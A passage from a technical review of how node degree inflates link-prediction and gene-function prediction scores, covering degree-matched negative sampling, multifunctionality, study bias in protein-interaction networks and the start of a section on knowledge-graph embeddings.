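| Two ordinary items | 1 | 22% | 81% | 40.5% |

Weighting the last column by the shares of hidden links gives an AUC of about 0.82. This calculation uses the degrees from before the links were hidden. A real test would give a lower AUC, because hiding a link lowers the degrees of the two items it joined, and an item with only one link drops to zero. Within the average, results differ greatly by kind of link. The score almost always ranks a hidden link between two hubs above an unlinked pair, but it does worse than chance on links between two ordinary items.

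No other use of the degrees would do better. A pair with degrees k and k′ is more common among hidden links than among random pairs by the factor

[k·p(k)/⟨k⟩] · [k′·p(k′)/⟨k⟩] / [p(k)·p(k′)] = k·k′/⟨k⟩².

By a standard result in statistics, ranking cases by this ratio gives the highest possible AUC for the information used. The preferential-attachment score therefore has the highest AUC of any score based only on degree, whether or not the network grew by preferential attachment. It does well because the test hides links at random and nodes have unequal degrees, so its high AUC is not evidence of how the links arose.

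A formula for the AUC is available if degrees are log-normal, meaning that ln k has a normal distribution with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying that distribution by k shifts its mean to μ + σ² and leaves its spread unchanged. The logarithm of the degree product is a sum of two such terms, so it has mean 2μ + 2σ² for hidden links and 2μ for random pairs, with variance 2σ² in both groups. The difference between a hidden link and a random pair then has mean 2σ² and standard deviation 2σ. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

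AUC = Φ(2σ²/2σ) = Φ(σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For σ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, this gives 0.69, 0.84 and 0.93. Quite ordinary inequality is enough for a high score. At σ = 1, an item one standard deviation above the middle has 2.7 times the median number of links.

Some tests keep one item of each hidden link and replace only the other. In these tests, degree alone gives an AUC of (1 + G)/2, where G is the Gini coefficient of the degrees, a measure of their inequality. In the hundred-item network, G is 0.43 and the AUC is 0.71. If a tester reports only the AUC of a sophisticated method on such a network, that score could mostly reflect how unequal the degrees are.

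### A baseline that beat half the field

In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in practice by running 26 methods on 90 networks. According to the 2024 preprint, the degree product had a mean AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th, ahead of 13 methods that had more information. With log-normal degrees, an AUC of 0.83 requires a σ of only about 0.95.

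*Disentangling Node Attributes from Graph Topology for Improved Generalizability in Link Prediction* (Chatterjee, Menichetti and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that configuration models, which estimate the chance of a link from degrees alone, outperformed three leading neural networks on a public benchmark of interactions between drugs. The configuration models scored 99 per cent of true links above the 20th-highest negative example, compared with 91 to 95 per cent for the neural networks.

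Chatterjee and colleagues then gave one of the neural networks an *inductive test*, which uses items absent from the training data, so that their past counts could not help. On a network of scientific co-authors, its result, measured against the 50th-highest negative example, fell from 71 per cent to 12 per cent. Some of that fall may come from the change of test, since new authors are harder for any method. But a much simpler network, given only the topics the authors had written about, reached 36 per cent on the same inductive test, so the topics contained useful information that the leading method had made little use of.

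The way developers train these networks helps explain why. They usually draw negative examples for training in the same way as for testing. A model that sees only degrees and minimises the logarithmic loss on equal numbers of both kinds of pair will learn the probability

kᵢkⱼ / (kᵢkⱼ + ⟨k⟩²).

In the hundred-item network, that probability is 0.97 for two hubs, 0.73 for a hub and an ordinary item, and 0.22 for two ordinary items. Learning these three numbers cuts the loss by about 30 per cent compared with guessing one half every time. A model can therefore improve easily early in training by learning degree, as the library loan model did by learning borrowing rates. Part of what remains may be much harder to learn.

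### Matching the degrees

Aiyappa and colleagues propose changing only how the test selects unlinked pairs. The tester writes a list in which each item appears as many times as it has links, draws two entries at random, and keeps the pair if it has no recorded link. An item with ten links is then ten times as likely to be drawn as an item with one, just as it is among the hidden links. Degrees in both groups now follow k·p(k)/⟨k⟩, so the degree product can barely distinguish hidden links from unlinked pairs.

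Aiyappa and colleagues found that this *degree-corrected sampling* lowered the mean AUC of the degree product from 0.83 to 0.54 and moved it from 13th place to last. The order of the other methods also changed. The remaining 0.04 above chance could arise even if the correction works, because discarding pairs that already have a link removes more hub pairs than other pairs. This leaves the negative examples slightly less well connected than the hidden links. In the hundred-item network, this effect alone leaves the degree product with an AUC of about 0.57.

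A degree-only baseline is expected to score low once the differences in degree are removed, so its low score can't show that the corrected test is better. To assess that, Aiyappa and colleagues compared both tests with a recommendation task, in which a method suggests partners for a given item. The ranking of methods on the corrected test agreed more closely with their ranking on the recommendation task. This result is more persuasive because many users want link prediction for making suggestions.

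Graph neural networks trained on the corrected samples were also better at detecting communities, groups of items with many links among themselves. This fits the calculation above. When the two kinds of pair have the same degrees, the best a model using only degree can do is predict one half for every pair, so training can reduce the loss only by finding some other pattern. An item's group is hard to infer from its degree but much easier to infer from which items it links to.

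Testers can also change which links they hide. *Missing links prediction* (2026) makes the same observation about random hiding and tries alternatives. In one, the tester picks an item, with every item equally likely, and then hides one of its links at random. On yearly networks from an interbank lending market, every method did worse under such schemes, and the paper concludes that existing algorithms perform better for better-connected items. However, picking an item first removes the bias from only one end of each link. If degrees are log-normal and an item's degree is unrelated to its neighbours' degrees, the AUC of the degree product falls from Φ(σ) to Φ(σ/2), or from 0.84 to 0.69 at σ = 1.

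*Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) uses a parameter, β, to control which links are hidden for testing. It selects links for training and validation with probability proportional to (kᵢkⱼ)^β, where kᵢ and kⱼ are the degrees of the two linked nodes, and leaves the rest for the test. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary random hiding. A positive β tends to keep links between hubs for training and leave links between less connected nodes for the test, and a negative β does the reverse. A tester can vary β to see how a method's score changes with the kind of link it has to find, but someone still has to decide which kind matters.

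### Gains that reversed

Two re-tests from 2026 show how the correction affects particular results. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, examined *fusion*, a common way of improving simple methods. Many of these methods score a pair by its shared neighbours. *Resource allocation*, for example, adds up 1/k over those neighbours, where k is the neighbour's degree, so a shared hub counts for little. Such scores are zero for every pair without a common neighbour, including some true links. A fusion method adds a measure of how important the two items are in the whole network, so these pairs can also score above zero.

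Zhang and Zhao's version takes an importance C between 0 and 1 for each item, based on a model of competition between neighbours. If S is the original score, the new one is

- S · (1 + 5·CᵢCⱼ) if i and j share a neighbour,
- 0.1 · CᵢCⱼ if they do not.

They applied it to seven existing scores on eight networks with between 105 and 7,066 items. On the standard test all seven improved on average, by between 0.001 and 0.009 in AUC. For three of them, the improvement was statistically significant across the networks. Then they kept the hidden links and the scores the same and changed only the negative examples. Six of the seven gains turned into losses, of up to 0.012. The averages for resource allocation were as follows:

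| Score | AUC, random negatives | AUC, degree-matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Degree product | 0.774 | 0.508 |
| Resource allocation | 0.922 | 0.853 |
| Resource allocation with fusion | 0.926 | 0.842 |

With matched degrees, the fused version did worse than plain resource allocation on all eight networks. Zhang and Zhao had used every unlinked pair as a negative example in the first column, so they also checked whether the number of negatives was responsible. When they drew an equal number at random, the degree product still scored 0.773, so the cause was which pairs the test included, and their number hardly mattered.

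They attribute this to the correlation between importance and degree. The second line of the formula scores pairs of important items higher than pairs of unimportant ones, which helps only when the negative examples are mostly unimportant. An older fusion method was even closer to a degree count because it measured importance with Google's PageRank, whose rank correlation with degree was between 0.90 and 0.99 on four of the networks. A developer can therefore add degree to a method unintentionally by using another measure that correlates with it.

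Matching degrees lowered scores much more on some networks than on others. On a network of votes among Wikipedia editors, the degree product scored 0.933 on the standard test and beat resource allocation at 0.920, but with matched degrees it scored about 0.53 and resource allocation 0.69. On a network of Facebook friends, resource allocation fell only from 0.993 to 0.984, because shared friends identify friendships well regardless of how popular the people are.

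The problem seems to be mostly that the test was bad from the start, not that it collapsed as a proxy under optimisation. The degree product would have scored 0.83 on those 90 networks even if nobody had developed a method with the test in mind. But selecting methods by this test can still make matters worse. A developer who used the standard AUC to choose between the two versions of resource allocation would pick the fused one, which is worse at telling apart pairs of similar degree.

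AUC also doesn't measure accuracy at the top of a ranking specifically. Zhang and Zhao therefore也 checked how many of the highest-ranked pairs were hidden links, taking as many pairs as there were hidden links. On this measure, fusion made resource allocation slightly worse on seven of the eight networks, even without any correction for degree. A random-walk method had the highest average AUC of the methods compared, at 0.926, but on the Wikipedia vote network only 2 per cent of its top pairs were hidden links, compared with 12 per cent for resource allocation.

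The other re-test, *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (Novák, Rečka and colleagues, 2026), used a crawl of 383 sites on Tor, a network that hides where its sites are. Two groups of directories, 55 sites in total, send out 95 per cent of the 2,067 links between sites, and three-quarters of the sites link to no other site. A random pair therefore usually starts from a site with no outgoing links, so it is easy to guess that the pair is not linked.

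Because the links have a direction, Novák and colleagues multiplied the number of links going out of the first site by the number coming into the second. This score had an AUC of 0.976 with random negative examples. In a preliminary round, they also tried negative examples that were meant to be hard because of the sites' content or position in the network. The score did slightly better on those, with an AUC of up to 0.989, so examples that look difficult to a researcher can evidently still be easy to reject by degree.

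Degree-corrected sampling reduced the AUC to 0.665, but the sites that sent the true links still differed somewhat from those in the negative examples. Novák and colleagues then kept the source of each hidden link and replaced its target with an unlinked site that had nearly the same number of incoming links. The degree score's AUC fell to 0.550. A regression on links and page text, which had scored 0.967 with random negatives in the preliminary round, scored 0.672 with this stricter matching. A graph autoencoder, a type of neural network, scored 0.899. Most of its success came from the text of the pages, since it reached 0.907 with the text alone and only 0.769 with the link structure alone.

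### When degree is a real signal

The main objection to correcting for degree is that hubs do have more links. In the hundred-item network, about 58 per cent of the pairs of hubs are linked, compared with half a per cent of the pairs of ordinary items. Someone who can check only one pair and just wants to find a link should check a pair of hubs. If the network also grows by preferential attachment, unlinked pairs of hubs will be more likely than other unlinked pairs to become linked later.

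The corrected test has a serious problem in the extreme case where links form purely by preferential attachment, so that the chance of a link between two items depends only on the product of their degrees. The degree product is then the best possible predictor. But the corrected test draws its negative examples by the same rule, so it would give every method a score of about 0.5, including one that used the exact rule.

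The standard test can't show how often real networks come close to this, because the degree product succeeds there whatever process made the links. Dated links are better evidence because they show whether items that were popular earlier gain more links later. *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?* (2025) cites recent work in which simple popularity rules were competitive with leading models at forecasting links. In its own experiment on artificial networks that grew by preferential attachment, all the models learned the pattern. The average probability they gave to possible new links rose from about 0.1 for the least connected items to between 0.6 and 0.7 for the most connected. This is the right pattern to learn when the goal is to forecast traffic on next month's network.

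Test sets can still favour well-connected items when the data are split by date. Zhang and Zhao cite work by Yılmaz and colleagues, who found that this bias persists from one snapshot of a network to the next. An item's degree can also keep growing for reasons that have little to do with the item itself. *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* attributes uneven degrees in biomedical networks both to natural forces such as preferential attachment and to the way researchers carried out their studies. A protein may have many recorded partners because it interacts with many others, or because many laboratories have looked for its partners. Past degree would help to predict the next entry in the database in both cases, but it would help to predict the biology only in the first.

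The dark-web study provides some of the best evidence for the objection. Besides scoring sampled pairs, Novák and colleagues took each hidden link and ranked its true target among all the sites the source might have linked to. The source's own degree is the same for every candidate, so the degree score ranks candidates only by their incoming links. It therefore gives every source the same list, except that it leaves out sites the source already links to. These predictions are nonspecific, yet they placed the true target in the top ten 37 per cent of the time. The regression on links and text did so 22 per cent of the time, although it had clearly outperformed the degree score on matched pairs.

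The graph autoencoder did better than both, with 50 per cent, but its lead depended on the directories, which supply most of the links. Novák and colleagues also averaged the inverse rank of the true target, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. When they gave every source equal weight, the autoencoder averaged 0.145 and the degree score 0.147. This is one small network with very unusual hubs, so it is weak evidence against the agreement that Aiyappa and colleagues found across many networks. But it shows that a method can do better on matched pairs and still give worse suggestions than a list of the most popular sites.

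Tests with random negatives measure how well a method finds links of any kind, while tests with matched negatives measure how well it chooses among items that are equally well connected. Random negatives suit a user who wants to forecast server load, but a user who already knows which proteins have many known links, and wants to find which one interacts with a particular protein, needs matched negatives. Reporting both results beside the degree-only baseline takes little extra work and lets readers see how much of a result comes from degree. Other ways to separate out the effect of degree include the baseline in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, which shuffles the links while preserving every item's degree, and the popularity-adjusted metrics that some researchers use for knowledge graphs.

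### Who gets the worse predictions

On the drug benchmark, Chatterjee and colleagues found that a simple neural network did much better on hubs than on drugs with few recorded interactions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance* that predictions aren't generally worse for items with few links. They had graph neural networks suggest ten partners for each item, and ranked each candidate against all the others instead of a small sample. Results got worse on every metric as degree increased in a large network of co-authors, while in a citation network they first improved and then declined.

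Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. Suppose an untrained method picks K partners at random from N items for an item with g hidden links. On average, it finds K·g/N of those links. Its expected *precision*, the share of its suggestions that are right, is therefore g/N, and its expected *recall*, the share of the hidden links that it finds, is K/N. With 10,000 items and ten suggestions, expected precision is 0.5 per cent for an item with 50 hidden links and 0.01 per cent for an item with one, while expected recall is 0.1 per cent for both. Wang and colleagues prove that precision rises with degree in this way even when the method has learned nothing.

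With ten suggestions per item, even a perfect method can't exceed 10 per cent precision for an item with one hidden link, or 20 per cent recall for an item with 50. Precision therefore makes poorly connected items look neglected, and recall can do the same to hubs, whatever the method has learned. A claim that a system fails obscure items therefore means little unless the metric is stated.

The metric doesn't explain everything, since the decline on the co-author network also appeared under precision. Wang and colleagues found that, in their data, performance correlated about 80 per cent more strongly with how much an item's surroundings overlap with those of its neighbours than with degree. This helps explain why a hub's links can be hard to predict. A scientist with four co-authors has probably worked with four people who know one another, and the next co-author is likely to come from the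 same circle. A scientist with several hundred co-authors has worked with many groups that have little contact with one another, so knowing most of those co-authors doesn't help much in predicting the next.

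## Gene functions and protein interactions predicted from degree alone

Humans have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins, and biologists know far more about some of them than about others. To guess what a little-known gene does, they often rely on *guilt by association*, the principle that a gene probably shares the functions of the genes linked to it. For example, if a gene's protein binds to five proteins that repair DNA, the gene is probably involved in DNA repair. Genes can also be linked by *coexpression*, meaning they tend to be active in the same samples. Biologists usually take the known functions from the Gene Ontology (GO), a catalogue of what genes do.

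The simplest algorithm counts neighbours. Let yⱼ = 1 if the catalogue lists a given function for gene j, and 0 otherwise. The score of gene i for that function is

score(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ.

If one gene in fifty has a given function, and links are unrelated to function, a gene with 10 links will have on average 0.2 neighbours with the function, and a gene with 500 links will have 10. The gene with 500 links therefore scores higher for this function, and likewise for every other function. More careful algorithms give less weight to the links of hubs, but this does not remove the effect of degree.

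### One ranking for every function

Researchers usually test these algorithms by *cross-validation*. They hide a function from some of the genes known to have it and check whether the algorithm ranks those genes above the rest. An AUC above 0.7 counts as good. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, put all human genes in a single fixed order and used it as the prediction for every function. The mean AUC was 0.90.

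They sorted the genes by *multifunctionality*, which is roughly the number of functions that GO lists for a gene. The exact formula follows from the definition of the AUC. If n_in genes have a function and n_out genes do not, there are n_in · n_out pairs to compare. Now let gene g swap places with gene h just above it. The AUC rises by 1/(n_in · n_out) for each function that only g has, and falls by the corresponding amount for each function that only h has. The order with the highest mean AUC therefore sorts genes by

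s(g) = Σ 1/(n_in · n_out),

where the sum runs over the functions of g.

In a set of six genes, for example, A and B share one function, A and C share a second, B and D share a third, and E and F have none. Ranking the genes in the order A, B, C, D, E, F for all three functions gives AUCs of 1, 7/8 and 5/8, an average of 0.83.

The figure of 0.90 is circular. In the example, A ranks first because of the same functions on which the test then scores it, and none of them were hidden. Gillis and Pavlidis make the same point and do not offer the list as a predictor. The figure measures how unevenly GO distributes functions among genes. An algorithm that assigns new functions to genes that already have many will score well on average, whatever else it does.

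Degree offers a way to do this without looking at the functions. Gillis and Pavlidis took a network of 74,932 interactions among the proteins of 9,180 genes, sorted the genes by degree, and again used one list for every function. The mean AUC was 0.63. GeneMANIA, a leading guilt-by-association algorithm, had all the links to work with and reached 0.70. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, degree alone did about two-thirds as well. Results were similar for coexpression and for KEGG, another database of gene functions:

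| Links | Functions | GeneMANIA | Degree only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | GO | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Protein interactions | KEGG | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Coexpression | GO | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Coexpression | KEGG | 0.63 | 0.56 |

One can count a protein's partners without knowing any gene's function, so the degree figures are not circular. But records of interactions and records of gene function are not wholly independent. *Gene Function Prediction from Functional Association Networks* (Lehtinen, Lees and colleagues, 2015) cites a later analysis by Gillis and Pavlidis, which found that 13 per cent of the annotations of functions shared by interacting proteins came from the same publication that reported the interaction.

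Degree works because it partly reproduces the multifunctionality ranking, though the match need not be close. In one coexpression network, the rank correlation between degree and number of functions was only 0.28. But Gillis and Pavlidis found that across 47 such networks, degree's AUC correlated at 0.96 with how well degree matched multifunctionality. GeneMANIA's performance across GO functions in the protein network correlated at 0.95 with degree's, even though GeneMANIA first reduces the weight of links between well-connected genes.

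The links did add something near the top of the ranking, depending on the measure. On average, 3.8 per cent of GeneMANIA's top 50 genes were right, about 14 times the chance rate, but a single list tuned to this measure, which is also circular, got 4.7 per cent. On a measure that gives much more weight to the first few places, GeneMANIA scored 0.10 and the single list 0.037.

### A network built from degrees

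A sophisticated algorithm could succeed on the same functions as link counting while using a quite different method. To check, Gillis and Pavlidis built an artificial network that contains no information about which genes really interact. For every pair of genes, they multiplied the two degrees, then linked the pairs with the highest products until the network was as dense as the real one. They call this an *individual property network* because each link depends only on a property that each gene has on its own.

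In the artificial network, a gene with a higher degree than another is linked to all of that gene's neighbours and usually to others as well. The neighbours of any gene are therefore the best-connected genes, so an algorithm that spreads functions along the links will mostly assign them to hubs.

GeneMANIA predicted KEGG pathways almost as well from this network as from the real protein interactions. This was its best task, so most of its success there didn't require knowing which proteins interact. Gillis and Pavlidis also compared the two kinds of network in yeast without a prediction algorithm, by measuring how similar the functions of linked genes were. Random links scored 0.23, links based on degree 0.37, and the real links of seven networks combined 0.41. Degree thus accounts for about three-quarters of the gain over random links. In BioGRID, one of the seven, links based on degree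 scored 0.40 and the real links 0.65, so degree accounts for only about two-fifths of the gain. The real links therefore carry much more information in some databases than in others.

An average can also hide large differences between functions. For two functions, Gillis and Pavlidis generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its degree. The first function had an AUC of 0.67 in the real network, and fewer than one in a thousand random networks reached that value. The second had an AUC of 0.78, but about 35 in a thousand reached it. The function with the lower AUC therefore had stronger evidence of guilt by association.

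### A few links that carry the information

The real links did beat the artificial ones, though not by much. In a second study, *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2012) looked for the links responsible. They scored the rankings by *average precision*, which is calculated by finding, at each correct gene, the share of genes ranked so far that are correct, and then averaging these shares. A mouse network with 4.5 million links had a mean average precision of 0.047, and a network of 23 links among 45 genes matched it.

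Average precision helps explain how this is possible. If a function has 20 genes to find, ranking one of them first and the other 19 far from the top gives an average precision of about 1/20, or 0.05. A link between two genes that share dozens of functions can rank a correct gene first for each of those functions. Gillis and Pavlidis call such links *exceptional*.

They chose the 23 links by looking up which pairs of genes share the most functions, so this result is circular, like the AUC of 0.90. It shows that 23 links can be enough for a good score, but a real network might get its score in some other way. The evidence from real links is better. Of the 100 most exceptional links, 26 existed in mouse data, and removing them cut the score of the best mouse network by 15 per cent. In yeast, Gillis and Pavlidis removed each of 72,481 links in turn and measured the effect on 1,746 functions.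 The 350 most exceptional links alone predicted function better than the other 72,131.

Protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together to do a job, were the main exception. Their members have many links to one another, so no single link matters much. For 91 functions that describe complexes, mean average precision was 0.33. Guilt by association works well for these functions, though mostly for finding further members of a complex.

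Exceptional links make cross-validation a poor guide to new predictions. An algorithm's score can come from a few hundred links between well-studied genes, while its predictions about obscure genes rely on the tens of thousands of remaining links. The score gives little information about whether those remaining links can be trusted. Users want to learn about the obscure genes, so the test score is a weak proxy for what they need.

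### Shuffling links while keeping every degree

*The probability of edge existence due to node degree* turns the random networks of the previous test into a general baseline for predicting links. It uses *degree-preserving shuffling*, which works as follows:

1. Pick two links at random, say a–b and c–d.
2. Replace them with a–d and c–b, unless one of those links already exists.
3. Repeat until few of the original links remain.

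Each swap takes one link from an item and gives it another, so every item keeps its number of links. Shuffling mostly removes any other pattern, such as groups of proteins that work together. The paper calls the fraction of shuffled networks in which a pair is linked the pair's *edge prior*. It estimates how likely the link would be if only degree mattered.

The paper also gives a quick approximation. For a network with m links in total (a different m from the one above), and a pair with degrees u and v,

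P = uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²).

With 1,000 links and two items of degree 10, P is about 0.10. With two items of degree 100, it is about 0.997, whereas the cruder estimate uv/m would give 10, which can't be a probability. The choice of method hardly matters for ranking pairs, since the edge prior, this approximation and the plain degree product had rank correlations above 0.98 and almost the same AUCs. But shuffling has the advantage of producing numbers that can be read as probabilities, since about a tenth of the pairs with an edge prior of 0.1 are actually linked.

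The paper tested the edge prior on 20 networks from Hetionet, a collection of biomedical links such as which drugs affect which genes. It then tried networks that cover the same items but come from different sources:

| Degrees taken from | Links to recover | AUC of the edge prior |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 20 Hetionet networks | The same links | At least 0.95 in 17 of 20 |
| 70% of the links in each | The hidden links | Above 0.9 in 14 of 20 |
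| Protein interactions drawn largely from the literature | Protein interactions from systematic screens | About 0.5 |
| Literature on which proteins switch which genes on or off | A systematic dataset of the same kind | 0.59 |
| Co-authors of preprints before 2018 | New co-authors from 2018 on | 0.75 |

The first row shows how much of a network one can reconstruct from degrees alone. It is not a prediction, because the degrees are computed from the same links used in the test. The second row is a prediction, and its AUC is still very high, as expected when links are hidden at random. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) found that even sequence-based models lost little accuracy when trained on shuffled links.

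The fall to 0.5 is more surprising. The two protein networks cover the same proteins, yet knowing which ones have many partners in one network was no help in the other. Missing data alone would not cause this, because the second row shows that degree still works when 30 per cent of the links are removed at random. The networks must therefore differ in which proteins have many recorded links.

One reason is that the literature-based network includes associations that a computer inferred from published text, while systematic screens look for pairs of proteins that bind directly, and miss many of them. *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* also cites evidence pointing to research attention as a reason. A gene's degree correlates strongly with the number of publications that mention it in networks assembled from small, targeted experiments, but only weakly in a systematic network.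 Co-authorship is a useful comparison because a preprint lists all its authors regardless of how much interest they attract, and degree kept much of its predictive value there.

### Study bias

*Study bias* (called inspection bias in the shuffling paper) is researchers' tendency to examine some items much more than others, so the records partly reflect how much they examined each item.

Wright, Colton and colleagues (2024), in *State of the interactomes*, examined 45 human networks, many of which draw on the same databases. Genes cited in more publications appear in more networks, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The correlation was lower, at 0.48, for networks that each came from one experimental source. Among the 266 most-cited genes, 80 per cent of possible pairs are linked in at least one network. Among 480 genes with a single citation, the figure is 0.1 per cent, or about 115 of 115,000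 pairs.

The design of some experiments introduces the bias. A laboratory selects a protein as *bait* and records which other proteins stick to it. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) combined 41,862 studies and found a correlation of 0.57 between a protein's degree and how often it had served as bait.

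They also showed that repeated testing with errors can create hubs where none exist, by simulating a network with no true interactions. Each test compared a bait with all 16,777 proteins and gave a false positive once in 1,700 comparisons. A protein tested once therefore gains about 10 false partners, and one tested a hundred times gains about 960. Laboratories use a few proteins as bait very often and most of them rarely, so the degrees in the simulated network followed a power law, as they do in the real one. Real proteins do interact, so the simulation can't be used to estimate what share of real hubs are false. But it does show that finding hubs in the combined records is not evidence that they exist in the cell.

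Study bias can also reinforce itself. If biologists choose their next bait from the proteins with the most known partners, those proteins gain still more known partners. A program that recommends hubs would strengthen this feedback loop whenever a laboratory followed its recommendations. Blumenthal and colleagues built such a loop into another of their simulations, though they say the real one is less direct because it also runs through databases of gene function.

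Predictions that start from protein structure can also favour well-studied proteins. Lambourne, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping*, tested a map of yeast interactions that other researchers had predicted with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a similar program. The confident predictions held up in the laboratory about as well as established interactions do. But they were concentrated on well-studied proteins, as the programs' training data were, and only 30 of 969 (3 per cent) were entirely new. In their own laboratory map, made by testing nearly all yeast proteins against one another, 1,382 of 1,880 interactions (74 per cent) were new.

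Study bias probably explains only part of this gap. The predicted map also favoured pairs with large contact surfaces, and many of the new laboratory pairs had too few known relatives in other species for the programs to screen them. The predicted map lacked the highly connected proteins (hubs) found in other maps, perhaps because hubs often bind through flexible regions whose shape is hard to predict. A system can therefore inherit a bias toward well-studied proteins without ranking them by degree.

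### Tests on later discoveries

The best evidence that guilt by association does more than count links comes from Lehtinen and colleagues. They gave algorithms yeast data from before 2010 and asked them to predict functions that GO recorded from 2010 onwards. This test avoids the circularity of using a gene's known functions to predict the same functions. Over 760 functions, the mean AUCs were:

| Method | AUC on later annotations |
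|---|---|
| Compass, their own algorithm | 0.83 |
| GeneMANIA | 0.80 |
| Degree only | 0.59 |
| Multifunctionality | 0.57 |

The multifunctionality ranking had scored 0.90 on human genes when the answers were included in the data used to build it. Here it did only slightly better than chance, and both algorithms did much better. The species and networks differ from those in the earlier results, so the comparison isn't exact, but it's hard to argue from these figures that the algorithms only reproduce degree.

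Lehtinen and colleagues also investigated a weakness in the test. Both algorithms did better on functions recorded soon after the cut-off date than on those recorded years later. Perhaps some of the early records were of discoveries that the network already contained, or perhaps experimenters had used the network to decide what to test. Either would make the algorithms look better than they are. Lehtinen and colleagues therefore tested the algorithms on experiments in which biologists switched off genes across the whole genome and recorded the effects. These experiments avoided both problems because they were newer than the network and covered genes regardless of how well known they were. In humans and flies, the AUCs fell to 0.65 for Compass and 0.64 for GeneMANIA. Some of that drop may come from the different species and the different meaning of "function", but it suggests that 0.8 was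 too high.

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a contest that is the main current test of function predictors, also scores predictions against later discoveries. In *On the state of protein function prediction*, Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026) report on its fourth round, which compared 148 methods after five years of new laboratory results. Predictions had clearly improved since the second round, but they were weaker in a new category, proteins that already had some recorded functions of a given kind and then gained more. In *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) found further gains, which they credit partly to language models trained on proteins and to better predicted structures. They too see a need for methods that make better use of what is already known about a protein.

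This category matters for degree and popularity because it concerns proteins that somebody has already studied. To do well, a method has to predict which function a protein will gain next, so knowing that the protein is likely to gain more functions isn't enough. Waiting for new results doesn't remove study bias from CAFA, because only proteins that someone chose to examine can enter the test. Lehtinen and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2011 contest in which Gillis and Pavlidis used only GO's existing computer-generated annotations to predict which functions laboratories would confirm next. Their predictions did about as well as those of the best entrants. That may be because the annotations were right, or because they influenced what biologists tested.

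### Are the hubs real?

Some genes do take part in many processes, so their high degree is at least partly accurate. TNF and TGFB1, two signalling genes that most biologists would call centrally important, are near the top of the multifunctionality list. Chaperones, which are proteins that help other proteins fold, need to bind to many partners. If hubs are real, a ranking that favours them uses real biological information.

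Blumenthal and colleagues tested which hubs remain after correcting for study bias. In the uncorrected data, the 50 proteins with the most partners were strongly associated with cancer, a heavily studied disease. The researchers then tried three corrections. They counted only the times a protein was caught by some other bait, divided degree by the number of tests, or used a single systematic screen. The cancer association disappeared each time. Chaperones rose to the top under the first correction, which makes biological sense, but not under the other two, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove any of the corrections removes all the bias. So there probably are real hubs, but the well-known disease genes may owe much of their degree to how heavily they have been studied.

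Other evidence for real hubs is ambiguous. *Protein–protein interaction network architecture of human polygenic traits* (2026) reports that genes associated with human traits have more interactions than randomly chosen genes, even when only physical binding is counted and links inferred from text are left out. The paper concludes that this rules out annotation bias. But leaving out text mining removes only one source of the bias. The bait experiments that Blumenthal and colleagues analysed also record physical binding, and in those experiments degree rises with the number of tests. *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions* (2025) finds that well-studied proteins generally have more predicted partners in a computational screen as well. Researchers may have sensibly concentrated on proteins with many partners, or the program may have learned from data about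 the proteins they had concentrated on.

Wright and colleagues take a middle position, attributing the bias to experimental limits, curators' habits and the real importance of some genes. When they adjusted for how much of each protein cells make, the correlation between a gene's citations and its presence in networks fell from 0.80 to 0.59. Their explanation seems the most likely, but abundant proteins are also easier to detect, and the adjustment doesn't fully separate this effect from a gene's importance.

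Gillis and Pavlidis stress that their results hold whether multifunctionality is real or a product of how people study genes. They are right, because even a genuine hub gives a nonspecific prediction. In their 2012 study, they note that one can get surprisingly far by assuming that P53, a well-known tumour suppressor gene, plays a part in whatever process one is studying. This guess is often correct, but it is the same for every process.

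Suppose there are 100 processes. One hub gene takes part in 30 of them, and each of the other 70 involves a different obscure gene. A hundred laboratories each study one process and can test only one gene. If they all choose the gene with the highest degree, they all test the hub and 30 of them succeed, which is an excellent rate when there are thousands of genes to choose from. But every success concerns the same gene, and the roles of the 70 obscure genes remain undiscovered.

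Gillis and Pavlidis point out that forcing every gene to have the same number of links would remove the effect of degree but also destroy any real information in the link counts. They suggest instead that biologists compare an algorithm's ranking for a function with the general multifunctionality ranking. If the two are similar, biologists can't assume that the predictions are specific to that function. *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* proposes two uses for the edge prior. Researchers who consider degree informative can use the prior as a starting probability and update it with other evidence, while those who want specific predictions can use it to correct each score for what degree alone would predict.

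## Disease-gene rankings from knowledge graphs

To find new drug targets, researchers look for genes involved in a disease. Many start from a *knowledge graph*, a network that connects entities such as genes, diseases and drugs with different types of links, often taken from dozens of databases. Each link is a triple (h, r, t) of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (melanoma, associates, BRAF), where BRAF is a gene. The knowledge graph Hetionet, for example, has about 47,000 entities and 2.2 million links of 24 types.

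An *embedding model* gives every entity and relation a list of numbers, which it uses to score triples that nobody has recorded. TransE, one of the oldest such models and still a competitive one, uses the score

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖,

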